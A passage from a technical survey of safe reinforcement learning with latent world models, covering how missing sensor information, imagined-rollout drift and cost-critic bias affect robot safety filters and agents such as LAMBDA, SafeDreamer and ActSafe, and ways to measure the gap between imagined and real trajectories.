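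In the prediction gap experiment, the robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. More than five grains on the plate counted as a spill. The camera could show spilled rice but not the inside of the bottle. A tactile sensor on the robot's finger helped distinguish full bottles from empty ones. The world models for this task predicted the features of a pretrained vision network. They learned from 650 trajectories, half with an empty bottle.

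Kim and colleagues then ran 50 trials with a full bottle, a policy trained to spill and no active filter. The colour-only model predicted a failure probability below 20% for over half of the 16-action chunks that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one chunk.

The hidden rice explains only part of this optimism. Since half of the bottles in the training data were empty, a well-calibrated colour-only model should predict a roughly 50% chance of a spill for a tilt that always spills a full bottle. A prediction below 20% is too low even without information about the bottle's contents. But a 50% prediction would still be imagination drift as defined earlier, because the comparison starts from the physical situation, in which the bottle is full.

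### Measuring what an observation reveals

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the current safety label $Y$. This is the amount by which seeing the observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) \;\ge\; H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(Y \mid X)\right].$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and $Q$ is the probability that a classifier assigns to the label. The classifier is linear and is trained on the output of the world model's encoder, which is kept fixed. Its probabilities are calibrated and evaluated on separate trajectories. Dividing the result by $H(Y)$ gives a score from 0, where the observation provides no information about the label, to 1, where it fully determines the label.

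| Task and measure | Colour | Infrared or touch | Both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, normalised information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Wax, accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Rice, normalised information | 0.962 | 0.221 | 0.968 |
| Rice, accuracy | 0.994 | 0.838 | 0.995 |

The colour images of the wax score much higher on accuracy than on information. Accuracy can mislead when failures are rare. If a tenth of the samples are failures, a classifier that always outputs "safe" is 90% accurate but provides no information. The wax results also rest on little data, since only about four of this test's 40 trajectories were left for the final evaluation.

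A low value may mean that the image lacks the information, that the encoder dropped it, or that a linear classifier is too simple to extract it. Training a new encoder directly on the safety labels, as Mootz and colleagues did, can show that the information is there if the encoder learns to predict them. If it doesn't, the images may still contain the information, but much better results with an additional sensor would suggest that they lack it. A single image also can't show how long the pan has been on the hotplate, though the RSSM's memory could in principle track this.

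For rice, the colour images score 0.962 because they show a spill clearly once it has happened. The measure concerns the present, so it can't reveal a prediction gap. Kim and colleagues therefore also gave each model three recorded time steps, had it predict the next 16 under the recorded actions, and compared its safety predictions with the real labels:

| Model | Safe, predicted safe | Failure, predicted safe | Safe, predicted failure | Failure, predicted failure | F1 |
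|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 75.1% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 8.3% | 0.899 |
| Wax, colour and infrared | 89.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 0.986 |
| Rice, colour | 75.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 23.2% | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour and touch | 75.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.991 |

The F1 score, with "safe" as the class to detect, combines missed failures and false alarms. The colour-only wax model missed no more failures than the one with infrared. Nearly all its extra errors were false alarms, which is consistent with a filter that assigned no benefit to lifting the pan.

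The two rice models look almost the same here, although the colour-only one was far too optimistic in the trials. Many of the recorded failures may have been easy to predict, for instance because rice was already visible when the rollout began. In the samples where the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time. In the equivalent samples for wax, the model with infrared was right about 93% of the time.

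### Two mitigations and their price

Kim and colleagues looked for ways to make a robot safer when it has only a colour camera at run time. For the wax, they kept colour images as the only input but trained the decoder to reconstruct the infrared image as well. The F1 score of the rollouts rose from 0.899 to 0.943, and the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though this training doesn't add temperature information to a colour image and the normalised information was still low, at 0.15.

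The filter learned how to respond to the danger but not when to respond. It intervened at an average of 0.52 on the infrared scale, where 0.75 marks failure, with a wide spread of 0.21. The filter that received infrared images intervened at 0.70, with a spread of 0.07. Each filter's results come from its best training checkpoint, so they may all look somewhat better than those of a typical run.

For the rice, Kim and colleagues changed the threshold at which the robot abandons a planned pour and left the world model as it was. They used conformal calibration on the 50 recorded spills, aiming to accept at most 12% of the action chunks that cause one. This amounts to setting the threshold at the sixth-lowest failure probability that the model had assigned to a real spill. The threshold came out at 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, which had assigned many real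 spills a very low probability.

With these thresholds, both systems spilled rice in 14% of 50 new trials with a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the system with touch went ahead in 60% of trials and the colour-only system in 18%. The colour-only system behaved almost the same whether the bottle was full or empty, and its threshold prevented most spills by stopping most pours.

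### Training with information the robot will not have

Reconstructing infrared images is one use of privileged information, which is available during training but not at run time. A simulator can provide much more of it, including the exact position of every hazard. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such information to train an agent that acts on camera images alone.

PIGDreamer trains two world models side by side, one on 64 by 64 colour images and the other on privileged data, which in one task included the relative positions of hazards and the robot's velocity. An "oracle" latent state draws on both sources, and a decoder learns to reconstruct both from it. A KL loss pulls the image-based latent state towards the oracle state, so the image encoder learns to keep visible evidence that helps to locate the hazards.

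During imagination, the image-based and privileged models run in parallel for 15 steps under the same actions. The actor receives only the image-based latent state. The reward and cost critics also receive the privileged latent state, and the paper describes privileged inputs for the reward and cost predictors too. At run time, the agent uses only the image-based model and the actor.

On three tasks from the Guard benchmark, the agent earned an average reward of 10.68, compared with 4.52 for SafeDreamer, an increase of 136% for 28% more training time. Its average cost was 4.59, compared with 4.24, so the privileged information helped the agent to earn more reward at about the same level of harm. On Safety-Gymnasium, another benchmark, Huang, Wang and colleagues report costs close to zero.

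Most of the benefit came from the latent state. An agent with the privileged critics but without the alignment with the oracle did only slightly better than one trained without privileged information. Privileged information can also do harm. An agent trained to copy a teacher with privileged access had an average reward of 1.08 and a cost of 11.87 on the Guard tasks. Such a teacher can choose actions based on information missing from the student's images.

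Huang, Wang and colleagues also argue that an agent without privileged information will underestimate risk, but their proof doesn't establish this because it takes the maximum over actions for cost as well as for reward. Suppose a hidden pillar is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the robot has to choose a side. Without knowing where the pillar is, it expects 0.5 collisions. With that knowledge, the maximum is 1 collision, which is the case the proof covers, but a robot that tries to avoid collisions would have 0. Such a robot therefore expects more collisions without the information than with it, which is the reverse of the proof's inequality.

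The method also made no difference on PointButton1, a task with moving objects. Even an agent with privileged access at run time did no better there, so missing information probably did not limit performance.

Privileged training can teach a model which visible cues matter, but only if there are visible cues to learn from. Wax changes its appearance as it melts, and a hazard that has left the camera's view may still be in the model's memory. An opaque bottle provides no cue if it looks the same full or empty until the rice comes out. Kim and colleagues did not try training the colour-only rice model to reconstruct touch, but it could hardly have learned to tell full bottles from empty ones that way. A robot that has to pour from empty bottles but not from full ones needs the tactile sensor, or something equivalent, at run time.

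## What safe agents built on latent world models have shown

Most tests of constrained agents that learn from images have used Safety-Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, and it incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone or touches an obstacle. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the budget for its total cost is usually 25. A name like PointGoal1 gives the robot, the task and the difficulty level. The Point and Car robots drive, while Doggo has to learn to walk. In Safety-Gymnasium, a robot that never moves incurs no cost, so a low cost is meaningful only if the robot also earns reward.

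### How predicted cost reaches the policy

LAMBDA, which As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, adds a cost head and a budget to the RSSM of the early Dreamer line. It tracks how the model's weights vary during training, which gives an approximate probability distribution over plausible models. It then draws five models from this distribution, runs the same policy from the same starting state in each for 15 steps, and keeps the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate.

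Suppose the five models predict rewards of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 14, and costs of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 31. The actor trains on the highest of each, a reward of 14 and a cost of 31, even if they come from different models. Because 31 exceeds the budget of 25, the multiplier rises, although the average predicted cost is only 19.6. Optimism about reward encourages the agent to try behaviour that might earn a high reward, and pessimism about cost discourages behaviour that could plausibly cause harm.

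This pessimism helps only if at least one of the five models predicts the harm. If all five omit the pillar, even the highest cost estimate is too low, and models drawn from one training run probably share many omissions. When As, Usmanova and colleagues replaced the maximum with the average for both reward and cost, the policies became less safe and earned less reward. Because they changed both together, the comparison doesn't show how much the pessimism alone contributed.

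LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag, the SafeDreamer variant that trains an actor in imagination, both update their multipliers from imagined cost, but BSRP-Lag uses a single model. In BSRP-Lag's update, Huang and colleagues sum the cost returns over the 15 imagined steps instead of averaging them, because this brought the real cost closer to zero. The sum is 15 times the average, so it could also compensate for a model that underestimates every cost by a moderate factor.

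SafeDreamer's two planning variants, OSRP and OSRP-Lag, sample 500 action sequences of 15 steps, fit a new sampling distribution to the best ones, and do this six times before acting. A plan counts as safe if its predicted cost, scaled up to a whole episode, is below the budget. Huang and colleagues use a budget of 2, so the predicted cost must average less than about 0.002 per step. They avoid a budget of zero because it might reject every plan, since the cost head outputs small positive values even in safe states. OSRP ranks the safe plans by predicted reward alone, while OSRP-Lag also subtracts the multiplier times the predicted long-term cost. The multiplier cannot exceed 0.1, which limits how far real collisions can change the ranking.

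*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduces Safe SLAC, an agent that learns a latent model to predict images, rewards and costs but never trains its policy on imagined rollouts. It trains its cost critic on real costs from the replay buffer and adjusts its Lagrange multiplier using the real cost of each training episode, so imagination drift cannot distort its policy.

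As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, train an ensemble of RSSMs and replace the predicted cost $c$ at each imagined step with

$$c + \lambda_u \lVert \sigma \rVert,$$

where $\sigma$ is the ensemble disagreement about the next state and $\lambda_u$ sets how cautious the agent is. ActSafe has no Lagrange multiplier. It uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the imagined cost approaches the budget. In an initial exploration phase, ensemble disagreement also serves as the reward, so the agent looks for unfamiliar situations among policies it predicts to be safe.

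*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) builds on SafeDreamer, but its agent first learns from a fixed dataset and then fine-tunes its policy in the environment. The cost critic learns from both imagined rollouts and recorded transitions. Another network estimates the probability that the policy will avoid violations. The policy mainly pursues reward when this probability is high and mainly reduces cost when it is low.

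| Agent | Cost that guides the policy | Cost that sets the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | Highest of five imagined estimates | Imagined |
| Safe SLAC | Critic trained on real costs | Real |
| SafeDreamer, BSRP-Lag | Imagined | Imagined |
| SafeDreamer, OSRP | Predicted for each plan | No multiplier |
| SafeDreamer, OSRP-Lag | Predicted for each plan | Real |
| ActSafe | Imagined, plus ensemble disagreement | No multiplier |
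| FOSP | Critic trained on imagined and recorded data | Critic's estimate |

Two papers from 2026 extend the approach. *SafeDojo* replaces the compact latent model with a video world model and trains large robot policies that follow instructions. *Pixels to Proofs* plans from images with a robust controller designed to satisfy the constraint despite prediction errors.

### Cost after training

LAMBDA stayed within the cost budget of 25 on all six of its tasks, with final costs between 9.1 on PointGoal2 and 23.1 on CarGoal1. The comparison by As, Usmanova and colleagues included three model-free methods, which learn without a world model. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) exceeded the budget on every task. Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, two standard algorithms for training policies, exceeded it on three and two tasks respectively. LAMBDA trained for one or two million steps per task,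 and the model-free methods for at least ten million.

In SafeDreamer, Huang and colleagues aimed for much lower costs, cutting the budget to 2 for all the constrained agents they compared. Across five image-only tasks, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag agent earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Much of the improvement may come from the underlying model, since SafeDreamer uses DreamerV3 and LAMBDA uses an older RSSM. On a simulated racetrack with barriers, BSRP-Lag had a cost of 0.43 and a reward of 25.3, while DreamerV3, which ignores cost, had a cost of 56.36 and a reward of 32.2. In a racing game where each step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the cost, BSRP-Lag reduced the cost from 580 to 0.04 and lost only 1.5% of the reward.

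Cao and colleagues later tested these agents on image-only tasks, with these final costs:

| Task | FOSP | SafeDreamer, pretrained and fine-tuned | SafeDreamer planner, online only | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 29 |
| PointButton1 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| PointPush1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 26 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.23 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 30 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 28 |

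FOSP also earned more reward than either version of SafeDreamer on all five tasks. The last column makes the model-free method look worse than it is. Cao and colleagues used its standard cost budget of 25, so a cost near 25 is roughly its target. Huang and colleagues made a fairer comparison on two tasks with measurements instead of images, where the model-free methods had a budget of 2 too. Those methods could reduce their costs but earned little reward.

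Other groups had less success with SafeDreamer. In tests by As, Sukhija and colleagues with the usual cost budget of 25, BSRP-Lag generally had higher costs and lower rewards than both ActSafe and LAMBDA. The camera views may partly explain the difference, because Huang and colleagues gave their agent front and rear views, whereas the ActSafe tests followed LAMBDA's set-up with a first-person view. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) confirmed SafeDreamer's very low costs but found that it gave up a lot of reward and failed to learn some tasks with walking robots. In one of these tasks, episodes could end before the 16 steps that SafeDreamer needs to start collecting data.

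Low average costs are also weak evidence about rare accidents. Huang and colleagues trained each agent five times and evaluated each run over 10 episodes, for 50 episodes per agent. Even if all 50 had been free of collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one episode in 17, at the 95% confidence level.

### Harm during training

LAMBDA's final policies met the cost budget, but the agent exceeded it during training on five of the six tasks. Its average training cost per 1,000 steps ranged from 17 on PointPush1 to 46 on DoggoGoal1, against a budget of 25. On PointGoal1, this comes to a total cost of about 34,000 over a million steps. LAMBDA's cost rate was 47% of an unconstrained PPO agent's, slightly higher than the 40% and 41% of the two Lagrangian baselines. Its advantage during training is that it learns most tasks in fewer steps.

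Hogewind and colleagues report safety costs only from evaluation episodes, so the harm Safe SLAC did while learning is unknown. Huang and colleagues plot SafeDreamer's safety costs during training and describe its behaviour as safe from the beginning.

As, Sukhija and colleagues designed ActSafe to reduce this harm. They prove that an idealised version meets the budget in every training episode with high probability. The proof requires a policy already known to be safe, smooth dynamics and a model whose uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. It does not cover the version that learns from images, which uses an ensemble of RSSMs. That version starts with 200,000 steps of data collection, about 4% of its training, during which violations carry no penalty. Afterwards it violated the constraint much less than LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO, and on three harder tasks with sparse rewards it did so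 only once. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

Violations remained common on a real robot. Cao and colleagues trained FOSP on recorded data from a robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Its inputs were images from a fixed camera and the position of the arm's gripper. They then added unfamiliar obstacles and targets. Before fine-tuning, the arm violated the constraint in 50% to 60% of tests, depending on the task. After 40 gradient steps of fine-tuning, the rate fell to 20% to 30%. These rates are rough because there were only 20 tests per task, and the experiment doesn't distinguish a failure to recognise a new obstacle from a failure to predict the arm's motion.

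### What caused the failures

Some of the failures had little to do with the model's predictions. LAMBDA earned almost no reward on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. Yarden As and colleagues suspected that the box blocked the robot's view of the goal. When they made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely, so the original failure came from missing information.

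Huang and colleagues tested a planner that uses the simulator itself in place of a learned model. Its predictions don't drift, but it still struggled to stay safe in tasks with dense or moving obstacles, such as PointButton1. They attribute this to its 15-step horizon and its lack of a cost critic to account for later harm. The planner also considered only 150 action sequences at a time. SafeDreamer's costs were highest on PointButton1 too, so at least part of them could come from the difficulty of planning around moving obstacles.

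Critics can underestimate cost even when an agent uses no imagined rollouts. Hogewind and colleagues first tried setting Safe SLAC's multiplier from its cost critic, but the critic was too biased for the agent to learn safe policies, so they switched to real episode costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) found the same bias in CPO and in a Lagrangian method, neither of which has a world model. The policy favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and the critic's updates then spread the error to earlier states.

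Huang and colleagues say that Safe SLAC cannot reduce its cost below a certain level because its world model is inaccurate, although its policy never learns from the model's predictions of the future. A latent state that leaves out an obstacle could still harm the policy, but the critic is at least as plausible a cause of the remaining cost.

The method of enforcing the budget can also be at fault. Safe SLAC slightly exceeded its budget on DoggoGoal1, and tripling the learning rate of its Lagrange multiplier made it considerably safer. When As, Sukhija and colleagues replaced ActSafe's logarithmic barrier with LAMBDA's Lagrangian method but kept the initial data collection, the agent failed to satisfy the constraint throughout learning. Both versions used the same kind of model, so a model that is adequate for one optimiser may still produce an unsafe policy with another. The two policies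 would have visited different states, though, and the experiment didn't measure whether the model was less accurate in some of them. Shmueli and Shperberg found that their team agents met a tight cost limit with a fixed penalty weight on cost but missed it with the learned multiplier. They take this as a sign that the cost estimates were not the limiting factor.

SafeDreamer's ablations suggest that its performance depends heavily on its latent state. When Huang and colleagues removed the image reconstruction loss on PointGoal1, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall. On PointGoal2, a larger random code led to lower costs. They conclude that a model that reconstructs images better also predicts costs better. Neither ablation shows whether the latent state that was smaller or trained without reconstruction omitted the hazards, lost them during imagination, or made the cost head's task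 harder. Giving unsafe steps more weight in the cost loss also affected how far the cost fell. Huang and colleagues suspect that this weighting offsets the scarcity of unsafe examples. LAMBDA weights its cost head in the same way.

Some of SafeDreamer's other weaknesses affected reward more than cost. On PointPush1, the best strategy is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, and both planning variants had trouble finding it. Huang and colleagues blame the limited number and length of the plans. BSRP-Lag found the strategy, but on PointButton1 it earned less reward than OSRP, possibly because planning at every step responds better to moving obstacles. On PointGoal2, which has more obstacles, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP because it also uses the cost critic's estimates.

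FOSP provides stronger evidence of faulty cost predictions. Cao and colleagues varied the ratio of safe to unsafe trajectories in the training data. Mostly safe data produced an aggressive policy that earned high rewards but often violated the constraint, and mostly unsafe data produced an overly cautious one. Imitation alone would have had the opposite effect, since FOSP's training keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data. Cao and colleagues argue that the model predicts costs poorly when the data are unbalanced, and that its errors affect the actor and critic. This fits the expectation that a model trained mostly on safe experience will underestimate danger. But the ratio affects the dynamics, the cost head and the critic, and the experiment doesn't show which of them failed.

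The clearest link between errors in the dynamics model and real violations comes from experiments without images in ActSafe, by As, Sukhija and colleagues. They used Gaussian processes, which provide explicit uncertainty estimates, to model a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The cost was a known formula, such as a penalty for spinning too fast, so there was no learned cost head that could be wrong. An agent that planned with the model's average prediction violated the constraints while exploring, but one that also accounted for the model's uncertainty did not.

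In the nearest equivalent test for agents with cameras, As, Sukhija and colleagues used ActSafe to train a robot to drive to a goal, then changed its motor gearing and the floor's damping after 300,000 steps. Without the disagreement penalty and the barrier, the agent did not always stay safe after the change. The old model must have been wrong about the new dynamics, but the policy and critics trained on it were wrong too.

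### Imagined cost against real cost

Drift in these agents is likely to be modest because their rollouts are short and start from real observations, and because continued data collection lets the model learn from accidents it failed to predict. The final costs were measured in the environment rather than in imagined rollouts, and the trained agents combined near-zero costs with high rewards. That would be unlikely if the models had missed most hazards in these tasks.

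Short rollouts don't fully remove the problem, because the cost critic, which estimates costs beyond the end of each rollout, also learns from imagined rollouts. Errors in the dynamics can therefore accumulate in its estimates even when each rollout is short. LAMBDA also relies heavily on imagination, with settings that amount to 12 million imagined training steps for every real episode.

Measuring the drift would require comparing imagined and real cost for the same policy and starting states. The LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and ActSafe papers don't make this comparison, and neither do the main experiments in the FOSP paper. Huang and colleagues show SafeDreamer's predicted video next to the real frames, 45 steps ahead under a fixed action sequence, but they don't compare the costs. Safe SLAC generates no imagined rollouts during training, so there are no imagined costs to compare.

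Shmueli and Shperberg did make this comparison, though not with images, and their model almost always underestimated the cost. Their agents still performed well. In a typical StarCraft battle, the stronger model-free baseline needed 10 to 20 times as many real interactions, and in the simulated robot tasks the agents earned 2.8 to 12 times the baselines' reward from the same amount of experience. An agent can therefore do much better than model-free methods even when its model underestimates cost by a third, so the good results of LAMBDA and SafeDreamer don't rule out a gap of that size.

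## Comparing imagined trajectories with real ones

A recording of an agent's real experience contains the actions it took and what followed. Replaying those actions in the world model shows how far the imagined future departs from the recorded one.

### The replay test

Suppose the small wheeled robot has driven down a corridor with its camera running, and the model has never trained on this recording. The test then goes as follows:

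1. The encoder processes the first few images and produces a posterior latent state.
2. The model receives the recorded actions one by one and predicts each next latent state with its prior, without any further images.
3. Separately, the encoder processes the rest of the recording and produces the posterior latent state for every later step.
4. At each depth $k$, the tester compares the imagined state and the heads' predictions with the posterior state and the recorded reward and cost.
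5. The tester repeats this from many starting points, with several random draws from each, and averages the errors separately for each depth.

The many starting points are necessary because a recording shows only one of the futures that could have followed. Wang and colleagues object to scoring a model against a fixed video for the same reason.

*Traj-LeWM* (2026) used this test to compare two world models on 1,500 windows, each from a different expert episode. Both models received three images and the recorded actions, then predicted the next ten latent states. Subtracting one model's error from the other's in each window made very small differences detectable. In a reaching task, the average difference over the first five steps was −0.0034, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0039 to −0.0029.

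Expert episodes usually contain few accidents, so a test for a safe agent also needs other recordings. *Rollback* (2026), which improves robot policies inside a world model, replayed eight failed episodes of a real block-extraction task, five times each. The pixel error grew from 6.8 in the first quarter of the rollouts to 11.8 in the last, but the reward model didn't report success in any of the 40 rollouts. That is encouraging, but with only eight episodes, a model that turned 31% of all failures into imagined successes would still have a 5% chance of passing this test.

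### Letting the policy act

In the closed-loop version, the policy acts on the imagined states, and the tester also runs the policy in the environment, starting from the same physical state. The policy's actions soon differ between the two runs, so the tester compares how often an event occurs across runs, such as a collision within 15 steps.

The open-loop test measures how well the model predicts the consequences of given actions. The closed-loop test measures how well imagined trajectories predict a particular policy's real performance, and the safety of an agent trained in imagination depends on this. The open-loop test is much easier to run because it uses existing recordings and doesn't risk crashing a robot, but it covers only actions that have already been taken. If the policy has found an angle of approach at which a pillar disappears from the model's predictions, replaying older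 drives won't reveal the error.

An open-loop test can miss large differences in how well models work for planning. *DDP-WM* (2026) compared its full model with a simplified one on a block-pushing task. After five open-loop steps, the simplified model had 18% more wrong pixels than the full one, and both had fewer than an established model. But a planner succeeded in 98% of trials with the full model and 62% with the simplified one. A planner tries many action sequences that no recording contains, which may explain part of the gap. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) also considers tests inside a decision loop harder, because they expose errors that build up as predictions and actions affect each other.

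*Inertial Video World Models* (2026) tested four versions of a robot policy on opening and closing drawers in a video world model, where the policy saw only generated frames. From the least to the most trained version, the imagined success rates were 13.9%, 55.6%, 58.3% and 69.4%. Separate real trials gave 0%, 63.0%, 79.7% and 87.1%. The imagined and real rates rank the versions in the same order, but the least trained version succeeded in 5 of 36 imagined attempts and in no real ones.

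*ProWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between real and imagined success rates. The fitted line was $y = 0.82x + 10.53$, in percent, so a policy that always fails in reality would succeed in about one in ten imagined trajectories. Before the model also trained on failures, the intercept was 18.41.

### Errors in images and latent states

A low pixel error may only mean that little moves in the scene. Dividing it by the error of a forecast that repeats the last real frame corrects for this:

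$$R_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat x_{t+k} - x_{t+k} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_t - x_{t+k} \rVert^2}.$$

A model's prediction error can be divided by the error of assuming that nothing changes, so a ratio below 1 means the model does better than that assumption. The same ratio works for latent states. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), it rose from 0.066 after one planner step to 0.189 after 15 planner steps (75 environment steps). Because the ratio stayed well below 1, the paper investigated causes other than prediction error for its planner's failures.

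Pixel error barely changes when a small hazard is missing from an imagined frame, but a model whose frames match the real ones poorly can also still be useful. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses an imagined outcome to check a robot arm's planned motion. On a measure of perceptual difference, one world model's frames were slightly further from the real outcome than a copy of the current frame was (0.247 against 0.236). A detector trained with these frames still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hazards and on safe motions) of 87.6%, compared with 84.9% without imagined frames and 93.6% with the simulator's true future.

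A comparison in latent space uses the states that the actor receives and needs no decoder:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\left[\, q(z_{t+k} \mid h_{t+k}, x_{t+k}) \;\|\; p(\hat z_{t+k} \mid \hat h_{t+k}) \,\right],$$

where $h_{t+k}$ is the memory updated with real images and $\hat h_{t+k}$ the memory from the rollout. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) measures a similar gap between posterior and rolled-out features. $D_k$ has the same blind spots as Hiremath's one-step KL term, namely real randomness and hazards that neither state records.

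A model can also lower its latent error by storing less information. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) compares models of soft objects trained with two objectives. One model's latent error was 8.4 times lower than the other's after ten steps, but that model's latent states varied mainly along about four of their 128 dimensions.

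Dividing the error by the variance of the real latent states removes differences of scale. Shah and Shrestha did something similar, dividing by the distance between unrelated states. A normalized error of 1 equals the error from always predicting the average state. The low-error models had normalized errors of 0.71 and 0.52, and the others had 4.4 and 7.2. Subramanian still does not conclude that the low-error models predict the physics better, because a narrow latent space is easier to predict.

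### Errors in position, reward and cost

A small network $g$ can learn to read the robot's physical state $w$ from the latent state, which gives an error in metres:

$$E_k = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(\hat s_{t+k}) - w_{t+k} \rVert.$$

A simulator provides $w$, while a real robot needs a tracking system to measure it. Since $g$ also makes mistakes, the tester should measure its error on posterior states too. The measure covers only the quantities the tester chose, so a model can predict the robot's position to the centimetre even if it no longer represents the pillar.

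The signed cost error at depth $k$ is

$$b_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat c_{t+k} - c_{t+k}\right],$$

and it is negative if the model underestimates harm. The equivalent measure for reward revealed the optimism that Berger and colleagues found. An average can hide mistakes, though, because one missed collision and one false alarm cancel out.

A confusion table separates misses from false alarms. For each depth $k$, it counts how many windows contained a violation by step $k$ and how many of these the model predicted, and does the same for safe windows. Counting violations "by step $k$" instead of "at step $k$" avoids treating a collision predicted one step late as both a miss and a false alarm. Kim and colleagues compared safety predictions in this general way. The table needs enough real violations, because even if the model catches all of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%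 at the 95% confidence level.

The following invented results are for 200 recorded windows, ten of which contain a collision with a pillar:

| Steps ahead | Pixel error, model | Pixel error, last frame repeated | Windows with a collision so far | Collisions predicted | Safety accuracy | Collisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.0040 | 2 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0080 | 6 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
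| 15 | 0.0012 | 0.0100 | 10 | 0 | 95% | 100% |

The model's pixel error is about a tenth of the baseline's, and its safety predictions are at least 95% accurate, yet it misses every collision. A missing pillar adds about 0.001 to the error of a frame, so ten windows with a missing pillar out of 200 raise the average error by only 0.00005. The predicted number of collisions per window is too low by 0.05, which is the entire actual collision rate.

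### Does the model use the action?

The model in the invented example would probably also pass the shuffled-action test that Hansen and Wang used, since its view of the corridor moves with the robot. The result of this test is the relative rise in error,

$$\Delta = \frac{E_{\text{shuffled}} - E_{\text{recorded}}}{E_{\text{recorded}}},$$

where both errors measure the distance to the recorded future. A value near zero suggests that the model ignores the action, but the action may also have had no visible effect.

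To separate these cases, Subramanian copied the full state of a simulator and continued it with two different actions. The objects moved differently every time, but 41.5% of the image pairs were identical after one step, so no model could have predicted a difference between them. Among the 579 pairs with the most visible differences, the model's prediction still changed only 0.5% or 2.2% as much as the encoded outcome, depending on the training run. Randomly changing the latent state by the same amount as the outcome changed moved the prediction 190 or 53 times as much as changing the action did. The model could therefore respond to its inputs but hardly used the action.

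*Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) also proposes comparing the real and predicted effects of changing an action. It notes that this comparison is limited to simulation because it requires exact resets.

A large $\Delta$ is limited evidence too. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) points out that it shows that the model uses the action, but not that its prediction stays the same when someone writes the same command in another form. It also doesn't show that the model responds in the right direction.

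*AnyGoal* found that the model's predictions were less sensitive to actions in regions where the expert in the training data had little choice about what to do. This could be dangerous in a model trained on careful drivers. If they always braked before a pillar, the model might imagine the car braking even when the action is to drive on.

### A drift metric that uses later images

Hiremath proposed the Drift-Fidelity Metric along with GIRL. GIRL's prior has an extra input $c_t$, which consists of features that a frozen vision network extracts from the real image at time $t$. The metric averages a latent divergence over the $L$ steps of a rollout:

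$$\mathrm{DFM}(L) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\, q_k \;\|\; p_k(\,\cdot \mid c_{t+1}, \dots, c_{t+k}) \,\right].$$

Here $q_k$ is the posterior at depth $k$ and $p_k$ is the prior after $k$ steps under the recorded actions. This differs from averaging $D_k$ only in that the prior also receives the features $c_{t+1}$ to $c_{t+k}$. These features come from the images that the rollout is supposed to predict. When GIRL trains its policy, no such images exist, so a network estimates the features from the memory. As written, the metric therefore does not measure drift in the rollouts that the policy learns from.

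The divergence also favours GIRL over DreamerV3, because only GIRL's prior receives features of the next image. If an obstacle is equally likely to roll left or right, even an exact prior has a divergence of 0.69 nats, but a prior that receives those features can reach zero without being any better at imagining.

GIRL's drift was 38% to 61% lower than DreamerV3's on standard control tasks. A version of GIRL without the extra features can't benefit from later images, so comparing it with full GIRL helps show how much those images matter. On three tasks with a simulated hand, where features of the body's recent movements replace the image features, drift was 3.92 for DreamerV3, 2.79 for GIRL without the features, and 2.28 for full GIRL. Access to later observations can therefore explain at most about a third of the improvement on those three tasks.

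The rest is still uncertain evidence of better prediction, because each model's divergence is measured in its own latent space and GIRL can lower it by storing less. The paper's text also has zeros where it should give the reductions for the hand tasks. A fairer metric would give the prior only the estimated features.

### A walker on slippery ground

In July 2026, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, argued that world models continue a motion from positions and speeds without accounting for forces such as friction. Their kinematic-consistency error is

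$$\mathrm{iKCE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \hat m_{t+1} - \mathrm{kin}(\hat m_t) \rVert^2,$$

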